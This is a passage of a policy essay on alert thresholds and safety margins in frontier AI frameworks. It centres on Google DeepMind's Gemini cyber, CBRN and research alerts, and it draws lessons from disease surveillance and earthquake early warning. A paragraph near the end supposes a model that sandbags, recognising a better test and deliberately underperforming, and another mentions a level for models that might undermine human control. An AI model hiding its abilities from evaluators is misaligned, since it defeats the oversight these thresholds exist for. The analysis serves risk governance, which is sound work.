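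The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably carry out such attacks alone. Google made at least ten attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. But there were only 13 challenges. If they were a random sample of similar attacks, a model able to solve a fifth of those attacks would still have about a 5% chance of solving none of the 13.

The harder test also doesn't quite match the definition of the critical level, which concerns help for attackers, who can do some of the work themselves. A model that completes four stages of an attack and fails at the fifth scores zero, yet it might save a skilled criminal weeks. Google's estimates of cost per phase are better suited to judging that help than a count of completed attacks.

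Because Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold, Google DeepMind did additional cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The new model was more capable, but the company judged it still below the critical level. The testers also tried Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power for reasoning. It did considerably worse once they accounted for the extra computing, and they saw no sign of greater ability even with large amounts of it. This makes it less likely that the tests understated the model's abilities by allowing too little reasoning, though a different scaffold might still have improved the results.

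| Model | Cyber alert | CBRN alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Reached | Not reached, under revised rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Reached | Reached |

Google concluded that none of these models had reached a critical level in either field. Its October report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on elicitation in cybersecurity and manipulation. Google also found that some components of AI research were becoming automated, but that the research process as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

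### Intermediate levels for biology

A single alert works poorly for biology because quick tests and laboratory trials give such different results. An alert tied to written tests would have gone off for nearly every strong model since early 2025, while one tied to a finished laboratory project might go off too late.

Intermediate warning levels would divide this distance into steps. A model could reach the first by outscoring experts at troubleshooting, the second by helping novices complete single laboratory tasks more often, and the third by helping them complete a harmless sequence of tasks that resembles the dangerous one. Each level would have its own response, such as classifiers at the first, a new laboratory trial at the second and restricted access at the third. The models of mid-2025 had passed the first level and, judging by the laboratory trial of novices, might have been close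 to the second.

A developer that uses intermediate levels can take modest precautions early without claiming that a model could help build a weapon. It can also give governments more information than it would by repeating "we cannot rule it out" for years. However, models may not reach the levels in order. A model might be very helpful with one laboratory technique and useless for another, and a clever attacker may not need every step that the developer tests.

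Google's tracked level for CBRN threats is a different kind of intermediate level, because it marks a smaller harm rather than partial progress toward a larger one. It didn't give an earlier warning in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the company could rule out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the tracked level, although the model had set off the alert for the critical level above it. Both findings can be true if the alert threshold lies below both levels, but a reader could easily be reassured by the first and miss the second.

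That alert was based on tests in which some of the experts who tried to misuse Gemini 3.7 Flash got accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the model needed expert steering to give certain details. The need for expert steering is a fair reason when the level concerns people with limited resources, who may have no expert to help them, but it is a weaker one if an expert can write down the successful prompts and share them. Average scores are also a poor guide to an elicitation gap, which depends on what the best users can do.

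### Choosing the margin

Critics can object that a safety margin only replaces one guess with another. Nobody knows the right elicitation factor, and a developer that picks 2 instead of 7 can avoid an alert. Google's framework describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels without specifying how much earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for these risks can be difficult.

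On a set of AI research tasks where a human-written solution scores 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, and Google DeepMind still placed it below the alert threshold. This may well be right, because the tasks cover a narrow part of what researchers do and one of the critical levels requires a model to replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. But the framework leaves so much room for judgement that an outsider working only from it could not have predicted where the alert threshold would be.

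Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements in the model after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but sets no minimum, so two signatories could use margins of very different sizes.

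The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to reduce the guesswork. Developers could estimate the elicitation factor from the same record of first and later results that helps them estimate a test's miss rate. If later results were typically twice the first but four times as high in one case out of ten, a developer could use a factor of 4 for severe dangers and 2 for lesser ones. Both numbers would come from past results, though choosing between them would still require judging how bad a miss would be.

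In the worked example, the margin equals about 6.6 months of progress, with 3 months for growth and 3.6 for elicitation. A developer that doubles *E* without good reason takes its precautions 3.6 months too early. The early start matters a great deal if the precaution is a pause, though little if it is better monitoring.

### Alerts that change little

Gemini models repeatedly crossed the cyber alert threshold, and each time Google concluded that they were below the critical level and continued to deploy safeguards. Gemini 3.7 Flash had updated safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, but Google DeepMind presented these as part of its continual improvements, not as a response to the alert. Google also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. A model that crosses the alert threshold may therefore get much the same treatment as one that doesn't.

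The first alert probably mattered more than the later ones. After it, Google tested further, used a harder benchmark and continued to deploy safeguards against misuse that it might otherwise have delayed. Later alerts gave the public almost no new information. An alert is supposed to mean that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, but Google assessed several more models over at least nine months without finding that any had reached it. At METR's rate, ability would have grown more than fivefold in that time.

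There are innocent explanations. METR's trend describes the best public models on mostly software tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line. The critical level also depends on expected harm, which may rise more slowly than skill. But the alert threshold could have been much too low, or Google could require too much evidence before it decides that a model has reached the critical level. A developer that sees repeated alerts without a model reaching that level should investigate both possibilities.

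A developer can make an alert matter by deciding in advance what it will do when one goes off. It might commit to a second elicitation team, monthly tests and a finished set of safeguards within six weeks. Google leaves more of this to its response plan. It did visibly restrict the release of Gemini 4 Argon, though. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that a selected group of trusted cyber defenders got the model first.

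### Moving the threshold

A developer may also raise a threshold once a model has reached it. Google's framework allows this for alert thresholds if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold can be reasonable, because an alert that goes off too early wastes effort. But the developer makes the decision when it has the most to gain from a higher threshold. In the example with a danger level of 100 hours, moving the alert from 28 hours to 50 would reduce the margin to a factor of 2, which is enough to cover the elicitation gap but leaves no room for growth.

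Google's biology alert disappeared for a while after a revision of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered it, and Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level itself, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. In September 2025 Google revised its framework to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, scored higher on some biology tests but did not reach the alert threshold under the new rules.

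Expected harm is arguably the better measure, because an ability that helps no attacker shouldn't set off an alarm. Google also kept its biology safeguards, so the revision didn't reduce protection for users of Gemini 3 Pro. But outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new rules.

The level for models that might undermine human control also changed status. In November 2025, Google described it as an exploratory critical level. Since April 2026, Google has used nearly the same definition for a tracked level. The tracked level doesn't require a safety case, but unlike the old level, it has explicit rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

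A developer that revises a threshold can show the effect by publishing the latest model's result under both the old and new rules. It can also set the new threshold before testing the next model, and keep the old precautions until an outside reviewer agrees they are unnecessary.

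## How disease surveillance sets its alert thresholds

Health agencies have been acting on incomplete evidence for much longer than AI developers have. They count people who fall ill, see a doctor and get the right diagnosis, who are often a small fraction of everyone infected. A low count can mean that a disease is rare or that most infections have gone unnoticed. Similarly, an AI model can score low on a test because it lacks the capability or because the test is too weak to reveal it.

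### What one case of polio implies

The *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, estimates that about 70% of people infected with polio have no symptoms and another 25% have only mild ones, such as a fever or sore throat. Type 1 of the virus paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, and doctors usually discover an outbreak through one of those patients.

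If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, the chance that *n* infections paralyse nobody is (199/200)^*n*:

| Infections | Chance that nobody is paralysed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 78% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 400 | 13% |
| 600 | 5% |

On average, 200 polio infections lead to one paralysed patient, but there is a 37% chance that they lead to none. That chance falls to 5% at about 600 infections, as the rule of three predicts. A country with no paralysed patients could therefore have hundreds of infected people.

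By the same arithmetic, the virus has infected 200 people on average when the first patient becomes paralysed, though the true number could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 600. If a health ministry waited for a second case to be sure, another 200 people would be infected on average, which is a strong reason to act on a single case. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on how countries report outbreaks, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even one case of wild polio.

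Vaccination can further hide a polio outbreak, because the inactivated vaccine prevents paralysis better than it prevents infection. Some countries therefore also test sewage, which can reveal the virus before anyone is paralysed. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had reported no cases of paralytic polio.

One valid success in an AI test shows that the model has an ability, just as one case of polio shows that the virus is present. A run of negative results can't prove that either is absent. Epidemiologists can also estimate the number of hidden infections from a polio case, because they know roughly how often the virus causes paralysis. AI testers don't know how often a dangerous ability shows up in a test, so if a model breaks into one network in ten attempts, they can't calculate how many other dangerous things it could do.

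### Statistical alarms

A single case of a common disease is no cause for alarm. A city that normally has ten cases of salmonella a week needs a way to decide whether sixteen are too many. Most automated systems estimate how many cases to expect, calculate how far above that number the count could rise by chance, and raise an alarm if the actual count exceeds that limit.

The Farrington method estimates this week's expected count from several years of records. A typical setup uses the same week in each of the past five years, plus the three weeks on either side, for 35 weeks in all. The method allows for any long-term trend and gives less weight to weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't make a new one look normal. It then calculates an upper limit for this week.

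The EARS rules, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed, need much less history. The simplest, C1, usually raises an alarm when the current count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days or weeks. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 3.2, the alarm goes off at 20 cases. A slowly growing outbreak can raise the average it is compared with, so another version, C2, leaves a short gap between the period used for the average and the current count.

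Both methods can miss a small increase that lasts for weeks. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

Here *z*ₜ is how many standard deviations this week's count is above the expected number, *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when the running total *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose *k* is 1.04, *h* is 2.26, and the city has 16 cases every week instead of the expected 10. Each week's count is 1.88 standard deviations too high and adds 0.84 to the total, which passes the limit in the third week. A rule that requires 20 cases in one week would never trigger an alarm. A developer could use a cumulative sum to notice a series of models that each score slightly higher than forecast, even if no single score looks alarming.

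### How well the alarms work

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts. They knew exactly when each outbreak began because they had added it themselves. Some of the simulated diseases were rare and others common, and some had seasonal patterns or rising trends. The results for five of the methods show how much they differ:

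| Method | Outbreak-free weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Outbreaks detected in their first week | Alarms that fell in a real outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83% | 72% | 24% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 81% | 71% | 10% |

The improved Farrington method raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the outbreaks. Bayes 3, which predicts the current count from past ones, detected slightly more outbreaks than the basic CUSUM and raised a quarter as many false alarms. A better method can therefore reduce both missed outbreaks and false alarms.

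The methods differed less in speed than in the share of outbreaks they detected. The improved Farrington method detected 43% of outbreaks and took 1.23 weeks on average to do so, while one version of CUSUM detected 81% and took 1.16 weeks. An agency that compared only the delays would think the two methods about equally good.

These figures partly reflect how Bédubourg and Le Strat set up the comparison. Many of the simulated outbreaks were small, and the methods were about three times as likely to detect the largest as the smallest. The comparison also used each method's recommended or default settings, and Bédubourg and Le Strat warn that other settings could change the results. CUSUM can be set to raise fewer false alarms. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* compared it with the EARS rules at equal false-alarm rates, using data on Ross River virus in Australia,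 and neither was faster in every respect.

Outbreaks can be just as difficult to detect in real hospital data. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) added artificial outbreaks to New York City emergency department records. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best of six methods based on changes over time detected only 19% of the artificial outbreaks.

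In the simulations, rising trends made false alarms 2.75 times as common. A developer that compared each new model with the average of earlier ones would have the same problem, because models keep improving and almost every new one would look abnormal. The developer would need to compare each model with the expected trend, such as METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks models can complete is growing.

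### Many series, many false alarms

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a health agency watches many diseases in many places. An agency that follows 100 diseases in each of ten regions has 1,000 counts to check every week. It would get about ten false alarms a week at a 1% rate, or more than 500 a year, and 440 a week at the basic CUSUM's 44% rate.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common outbreaks are. In the simulations, outbreaks took up 6.2% of weeks, and 58% of the improved Farrington method's alarms were real. If outbreaks took up 0.5% of weeks and the method worked equally well, only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

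AI developers face the same problem when they run many tests. With twenty independent tests that each flag 5% of harmless models, 64% of harmless models will trigger at least one alarm. Health agencies can keep a sensitive threshold because their first response takes little effort. An epidemiologist reviews each alarm, and most don't lead to an investigation. But Bédubourg and Le Strat warn that too many alarms can overwhelm the people who check them. They concluded that none of the 21 methods was good enough to monitor a large system reliably.

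### Two thresholds for meningitis

Bacterial meningitis causes repeated epidemics in the "meningitis belt", which runs across Africa from Senegal to Ethiopia. WHO's *Meningitis outbreak response in sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) sets two thresholds for areas with 30,000 to 100,000 people:

| Threshold | Suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 3 | Strengthen surveillance, confirm cases in a laboratory, distribute treatment instructions and inform the authorities |
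| Epidemic | 10 | Vaccinate the population, distribute antibiotics and raise public awareness |

In a district of 50,000 people, two suspected meningitis cases in a week trigger an alert, and five signal an epidemic. Doctors count a suspected case when someone has a sudden fever and a sign such as a stiff neck, without waiting for a laboratory result. Health officials can start preparing on the basis of suspected cases, but they must identify the germ before beginning an expensive vaccination campaign, because the vaccine has to match it.

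The size of the area matters because an average can hide a local outbreak. Suppose a town of 50,000 has 20 cases in a week and the rest of its district, with 450,000 people, has none. The town's rate is 40 per 100,000, but the district's is only 4, well below the epidemic threshold. WHO therefore advises splitting large districts into smaller zones. *High-spatial resolution epidemic surveillance of bacterial meningitis in the African meningitis belt* analysed 14 districts in Burkina Faso and found that counts from health centres often revealed epidemics earlier than district figures did, or revealed ones that the district figures missed. An AI model's average score can similarly hide one dangerous skill.

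WHO chose its thresholds after studying 136 district-years, each covering one district for one year, in which a particular strain, serogroup W, was the main cause of confirmed meningococcal disease. It treated a year as an epidemic if the total reached a set level, such as 80 cases per 100,000 people. By that definition, a weekly threshold of 10 detected 92% of epidemics, and 67% of its alarms were correct. A threshold of 7 detected all of them, but only 55% of its alarms were correct. For every 100 epidemics, this works out as:

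| Weekly threshold | Epidemics detected | Epidemics missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 8 | 45 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 82 |

Lowering the threshold to 7 would prevent eight misses but cause about 37 more false alarms. By the cost-ratio rule, this is worthwhile only if a miss is at least four or five times as bad as an unnecessary vaccination campaign. That campaign might still do some good, because a district that stayed below 80 cases per 100,000 could have had a smaller outbreak.

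About 60% of WHO's experts voted for an epidemic threshold of 10, and the rest preferred 7. But they agreed to lower the alert threshold from 5 to 3, and WHO made this a strong recommendation although the evidence was weak. An alert requires no extra treatment or vaccination, so a false one does little harm. WHO made only a conditional recommendation for the epidemic threshold, which can lead to a campaign costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per district.

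### A faster response

The same WHO analysis found that acting faster could achieve more than acting on less evidence. It estimated how many cases vaccination would prevent in each outbreak:

| Time from crossing the threshold to vaccination | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 17 cases | 46 cases |
| 2 weeks | 54 cases | 71 cases |

Responding within two weeks at the higher threshold prevents more cases than responding within four weeks at the lower one, and it causes fewer false alarms. AI developers can likewise set a higher alert threshold if their safeguards are ready in advance.

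WHO rated this evidence as low quality. Laboratories had confirmed only a small share of the cases, most of the data came from districts larger than the ones the thresholds are meant for, and WHO calculated the benefits of vaccination instead of observing them. But the data let WHO's experts estimate how many misses and false alarms each threshold would cause, and AI developers mostly lack such estimates.

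The thresholds remain in use, although WHO issued a new guideline for epidemics in 2025. WHO's *Meningitis Bulletin 2026 Week 26* (2026) lists 103 districts in alert and 13 in epidemic during the first half of the year. That ratio of about eight to one is acceptable when an alert mainly leads to closer study.

Any fixed threshold treats some nearly identical situations differently. In one week of June 2026, the health zone of Bili in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 9.8 cases per 100,000 people, and WHO's *Meningitis Bulletin 2026 Week 25* (2026) listed it as in alert. One more case might have made it an epidemic. Thresholds also work only where people report. WHO received just 22% of the expected reports from the country in the first half of 2026, yet the country accounted for 40 of the 103 districts in alert. Other districts there may have crossed a threshold without anyone outside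 knowing.

### Declaring an international emergency

No formula decides when an outbreak becomes an international emergency. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations gives governments four questions to ask about an unusual health event:

1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

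The International Health Regulations require governments to assess a public health event with four questions: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. It doesn't need a minimum number of cases or proof that an emergency exists. This threshold is much lower than that of California's rules for reporting AI incidents, most of which apply only after someone has been harmed.

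WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". In 2014, WHO declared one for Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. An independent panel later criticised the delay. One problem was that WHO could declare either a full emergency or nothing, which gave it a reason to wait. The panel recommended an intermediate level so that WHO could call for help earlier.

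Governments later added a level above the existing emergency. Since September 2025, the Director-General has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency" when a disease has spread widely between countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption. This lets WHO declare the lower level of emergency without implying that a pandemic is coming. It doesn't solve the problem of 2014, because WHO still has no formal level for an outbreak that is worrying but may not be an emergency.

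WHO used that distinction in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected ones. In a briefing three days later, the Director-General said this was the first time WHO had declared an emergency before convening its expert committee (WHO, 2026).

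Laboratories found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples, which suggested that many infected people had not been tested. Two people who had travelled from the Congo to Uganda's capital, Kampala, also tested positive within a day of each other, with no apparent link between them. If one in 100 infected people made that journey, for example, two such travellers would suggest about 200 infections. WHO concluded that the outbreak might be much larger than the official count. A single case of polio is so alarming for the same reason, because it suggests many undetected infections.

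WHO also asked for different responses to different evidence. It told neighbouring countries to treat even one suspected case as a health emergency and to begin isolating patients and tracing contacts within 24 hours. But it told all countries further away not to close their borders or restrict trade, because people would then cross at unmonitored places.

The alarm proved correct. According to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), the Congo had confirmed 321 cases by 1 June, though some of those people probably caught the virus after the declaration. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the total at 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Uganda, covered by the same declaration, had found no new cases since mid-July when WHO's emergency committee reviewed the outbreak in August (*Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The early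 alarm gave both countries a chance to respond, but fighting in the Congo made it much harder to reach patients. But a handful of cases isn't always enough evidence for an alarm, as the American swine flu campaign of 1976 showed.

### A test for the wrong virus

The 2026 alarm could have come earlier if the first laboratory tests had detected Ebola. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a laboratory in Bunia, in eastern Congo, tested samples on 30 April. Those samples and later ones tested negative for Ebola. Officials eventually sent samples to a more specialised laboratory in Kinshasa, which found the virus, and they announced the outbreak on 15 May.

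The laboratory in Bunia had used GeneXpert, an automated machine whose Ebola test had been the most widely available in earlier outbreaks. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that this test detects only the better-known species, not Bundibugyo. Its miss rate for Bundibugyo was therefore 100%, so a negative result gave no evidence about whether a patient had Bundibugyo, and repeating the test could not help.

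There may have been earlier warnings of the outbreak. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four previous reports of Ebola-like illnesses in the region. Investigators followed up each report, but the first tests were negative and nobody publicly identified another cause. Nobody knows whether any of these patients had Bundibugyo, but Bhadelia and colleagues argue that the cases need urgent investigation.

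A negative test should not end an investigation while the patient's symptoms remain unexplained. Similarly, evaluators should keep investigating a model that fails a dangerous task but does well on similar harmless ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Epidemiologists have long records of past outbreaks. The Farrington method uses years of weekly counts, and WHO could check its meningitis thresholds against 136 district-years. AI developers have only a few generations of models, and they often replace tests that have become too easy, which makes results hard to compare across generations. Disease alarms also perform worse when the record is short. *Early Detection of Meningitis Outbreaks* applied cumulative sums with baselines of only a few days to meningitis in an Iranian province, and the highest sensitivity of any version was only 52%.

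Health agencies can also confirm most suspicions. Bunia's laboratory used the wrong test, but a better test in Kinshasa settled the question within weeks. AI testers can sometimes confirm a suspicion too, for example when a model produces a working attack on a hardened browser. They usually can't do this for biological capabilities, because the only conclusive test would be to let someone try to make a weapon with the model's help.

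Disease alarms are usually raised after harm has begun. WHO can wait for ten suspected cases of meningitis per 100,000 people because most of an epidemic may still be preventable at that point. If an AI model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the first harm observed might be the catastrophe itself. Alert thresholds for AI therefore have to be based on signs of ability, which are harder to interpret than cases of illness.

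Epidemics tend to grow from week to week, so a district often passes the alert threshold before the epidemic threshold. AI capability can jump past both kinds of threshold from one model to the next, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network.

The most fundamental difference is that an AI model might react to being tested, which a virus doesn't do. The test used in Bunia missed Bundibugyo because it was designed to detect something else, and the virus could not have changed its behaviour to escape the test in Kinshasa as well. A model that sandbags might recognise a better test and underperform on that too. If it does, methods that assume no reaction to testing, including every calculation from polio cases to infections, will be too reassuring.

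The people who report outbreaks, like AI developers, react to the likely consequences of an alarm. A government that expects its neighbours to close their borders has a reason to delay its report, just as a developer that expects an alarm to delay its next release has a reason to test less thoroughly. WHO tries to weaken that motive by telling other countries not to punish the one that reports. AI developers have no comparable protection when they disclose a suspicion that their rivals keep to themselves.

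## How seismology decides when to warn

Seismologists have two separate tasks, each with its own problem. *Earthquake early warning* tells people that an earthquake has begun and that shaking will reach them within seconds. The evidence is strong, but there is almost no time to examine it. In *earthquake forecasting*, seismologists estimate how likely a large earthquake is over the coming days or weeks, often after smaller ones have struck. They have more time, but the probabilities are usually very low. Neither task involves sandbagging, because an earthquake doesn't change its behaviour when someone measures it.

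### Estimating an earthquake before it has finished

An earthquake begins when part of a fault slips, and it grows as the slip spreads. It sends out P-waves, which travel at about 6 km a second and seldom cause strong shaking, and S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 km a second and do most of the damage. Someone 70 km away feels the P-waves after about 12 seconds and the S-waves after 20. Seismometers near the fault detect the P-waves much sooner, so a warning can reach people's phones before the S-waves arrive.

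*Magnitude* measures the size of the whole earthquake, and each additional unit means about 32 times as much energy. *Intensity* measures how strongly the ground shakes in one place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, intensity 3 is weak, 4 is light, and 6 is strong enough to cause damage.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake early-warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One program estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude from the first few seconds of P-waves. Another uses the strongest shaking so far to estimate how much of the fault has broken, and a third uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved. ShakeAlert combines their results, predicts the shaking at different distances, and sends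 the prediction to the companies and agencies that deliver alerts. It revises the prediction as more data arrive.

The revisions matter because large earthquakes start much like smaller ones. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* found that the first three to five seconds of data did not distinguish earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 from one another. Better instruments would not help, because the rupture is still growing and its first seconds don't show where it will stop. An early magnitude estimate is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a prediction, much like an AI model's score on a dangerous task.

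### Why waiting uses up the warning

Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated the longest physically possible warning. They imagined a system with no delays that can always measure a rupture's current size but cannot predict its final size. They worked out the smallest earthquake that would normally produce a given level of shaking at a given distance, and how long a rupture takes to reach that size. They assumed the system could recognise such an earthquake halfway through its growth, and subtracted the time taken to reach that halfway point from the S-waves' arrival time.

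Shaking is measured as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. An earthquake must reach about magnitude 6.7 before someone 100 km away can expect light shaking of 2%*g*. The system could recognise this after 4 seconds, and the S-waves take about 29 seconds to arrive, which leaves 25 seconds of warning. The earthquake must reach magnitude 8 before someone 65 km away can expect 10%*g*. Recognising that takes about 18 seconds, and the S-waves arrive roughly half a second later.

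Being further away therefore doesn't always bring a longer warning, because only a larger earthquake can shake a distant place hard, and a larger earthquake takes longer to recognise. Warnings can be longer if the earthquake starts far away and grows towards the people who need them. Minson and colleagues modelled such a case, in which a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards to San Francisco:

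| Expected shaking that triggers San Francisco's alert | Warning time |
|---|---|
| 2%*g* (light) | 48 seconds |
| 5%*g* (moderate) | 33 seconds |
| 10%*g* (strong) | 19 seconds |
| 20%*g* (very strong) | 8 seconds |

Real warnings would be shorter, because McGuire and colleagues estimate that collecting the data and delivering the alert typically adds a delay of about 5 seconds. They also estimate that people need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on. If the alert went out only once very strong shaking was expected, people would have about 3 seconds left, too few to protect themselves. Alerting them at 2%*g* would give them more than 40 seconds, but the earthquake would have reached only magnitude 7 by then and would more likely stop than continue to magnitude 8. People in San Francisco would therefore take cover many times for minor shaking.

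ShakeAlert's record has improved since its first major test, the magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019. Only 25% to 30% of the places with intensity 6 shaking could have received a usable warning, and no recorded site with intensity 7 or more could have received one. The software gave too much weight to the first few seconds of P-waves, so its magnitude estimate could not have reached 7.1 even if every data link had worked. The USGS and its partners had rebuilt the software by the time a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest possible warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

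A low alert threshold can also make up for an early underestimate. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed data from the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through ShakeAlert's fastest program. The program detected the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in 4 seconds, but its early magnitude estimate was about 7. With an alert threshold of intensity 3 or 4, people in areas that later shook at intensity 6 to 8 could still have received up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning. The safety margin in an AI developer's alert threshold serves the same purpose when a test draws out only part of a model's ability.

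### Missed alerts and false alerts

Even if a warning system had an earthquake's final size immediately, it would often mispredict the shaking at a particular place. Shaking at two sites the same distance from the same earthquake can easily differ by a factor of two, because of the rock and soil beneath them and the path the waves take.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this matters by simulating 10 million earthquakes spread randomly across California. For each earthquake, the study calculated the typical shaking at a user's location, then randomly varied the actual shaking by a realistic amount. A simulated 480,000-year record for four Californian cities gave similar results.

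A user who suffers damage above 20%*g* could be sent an alert whenever the expected shaking exceeds that level. In the simulation, this policy missed 72% of the damaging earthquakes, and 31% of its alerts were false. It missed so many because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Only a tiny fraction of small earthquakes shake a site unexpectedly hard, but there are so many small earthquakes that they cause most of the damaging shaking. Similarly, if far more AI models score just below a developer's alarm threshold than above it, most of the dangerous ones might be among those the developer cleared.

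A user can catch more damaging earthquakes by acting on a lower probability. How much this saves depends on *r*, the loss that an alert could prevent divided by the expense of responding to it. If alerts catch a share *h* of damaging earthquakes and a share *q* of all alerts are correct, the formula used by Minson and colleagues gives the share of preventable losses that the user saves:

savings = *h* × (1 − 1/(*rq*))

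The last two columns apply it to a user with an *r* of 100, such as someone who only has to get under a desk, and to a user with an *r* of 5. Their example of the second user is a printer who can spend $200 stopping the presses to prevent a $1,000 jam.

| Act when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Savings if *r* = 100 | Savings if *r* = 5 |
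|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The person with the desk does best at the lowest threshold in the table, although nearly four in five alerts are false. The same threshold would make the system almost worthless to the printer, who would keep stopping the presses for false alerts. Minson and colleagues doubt that early warnings suit nuclear power plants, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

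### ShakeAlert's thresholds

ShakeAlert lets each delivery channel choose its own thresholds within limits set by the USGS. An alert goes out only if the estimated magnitude and the expected intensity are both high enough. The thresholds as of February 2026 come from USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026):

| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected intensity |
|---|---|---|
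| Wireless Emergency Alerts, sent to all compatible phones | 5.0 | 4 (light) |
| Apple's iOS | 4.5 | 4 (light) |
| Google's Android | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |
| MyShake, an app that people choose to install | 4.5 | 3 (weak) |

The wireless alerts have the strictest thresholds partly because they must meet the federal government's definition of an "imminent threat". People who install MyShake have asked for warnings, so it is reasonable to send them more. According to McGuire and colleagues, Android sends a silent notification where it expects weak shaking and a loud alarm only where it expects at least intensity 5.

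Low thresholds trigger many alerts for shaking that people barely notice. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts on well over a million phones across northern California. Most people in the San Francisco Bay Area felt nothing, as Piedmont Exedra's *Too close for comfort?* (2026) reported.

The USGS could reduce such alerts by raising either threshold. McGuire and colleagues found that the minimum magnitude could rise to about 5.5 without worsening performance in large earthquakes, since these pass 5.5 almost at once. But raising the intensity threshold from 4 to 5 would shorten warnings considerably, because the system would have to wait for the rupture to grow further before it could predict such strong shaking. An AI developer with too many false alarms could likewise look for a change that removes alarms about harmless models without delaying those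 about dangerous ones.

### An earthquake that never happened

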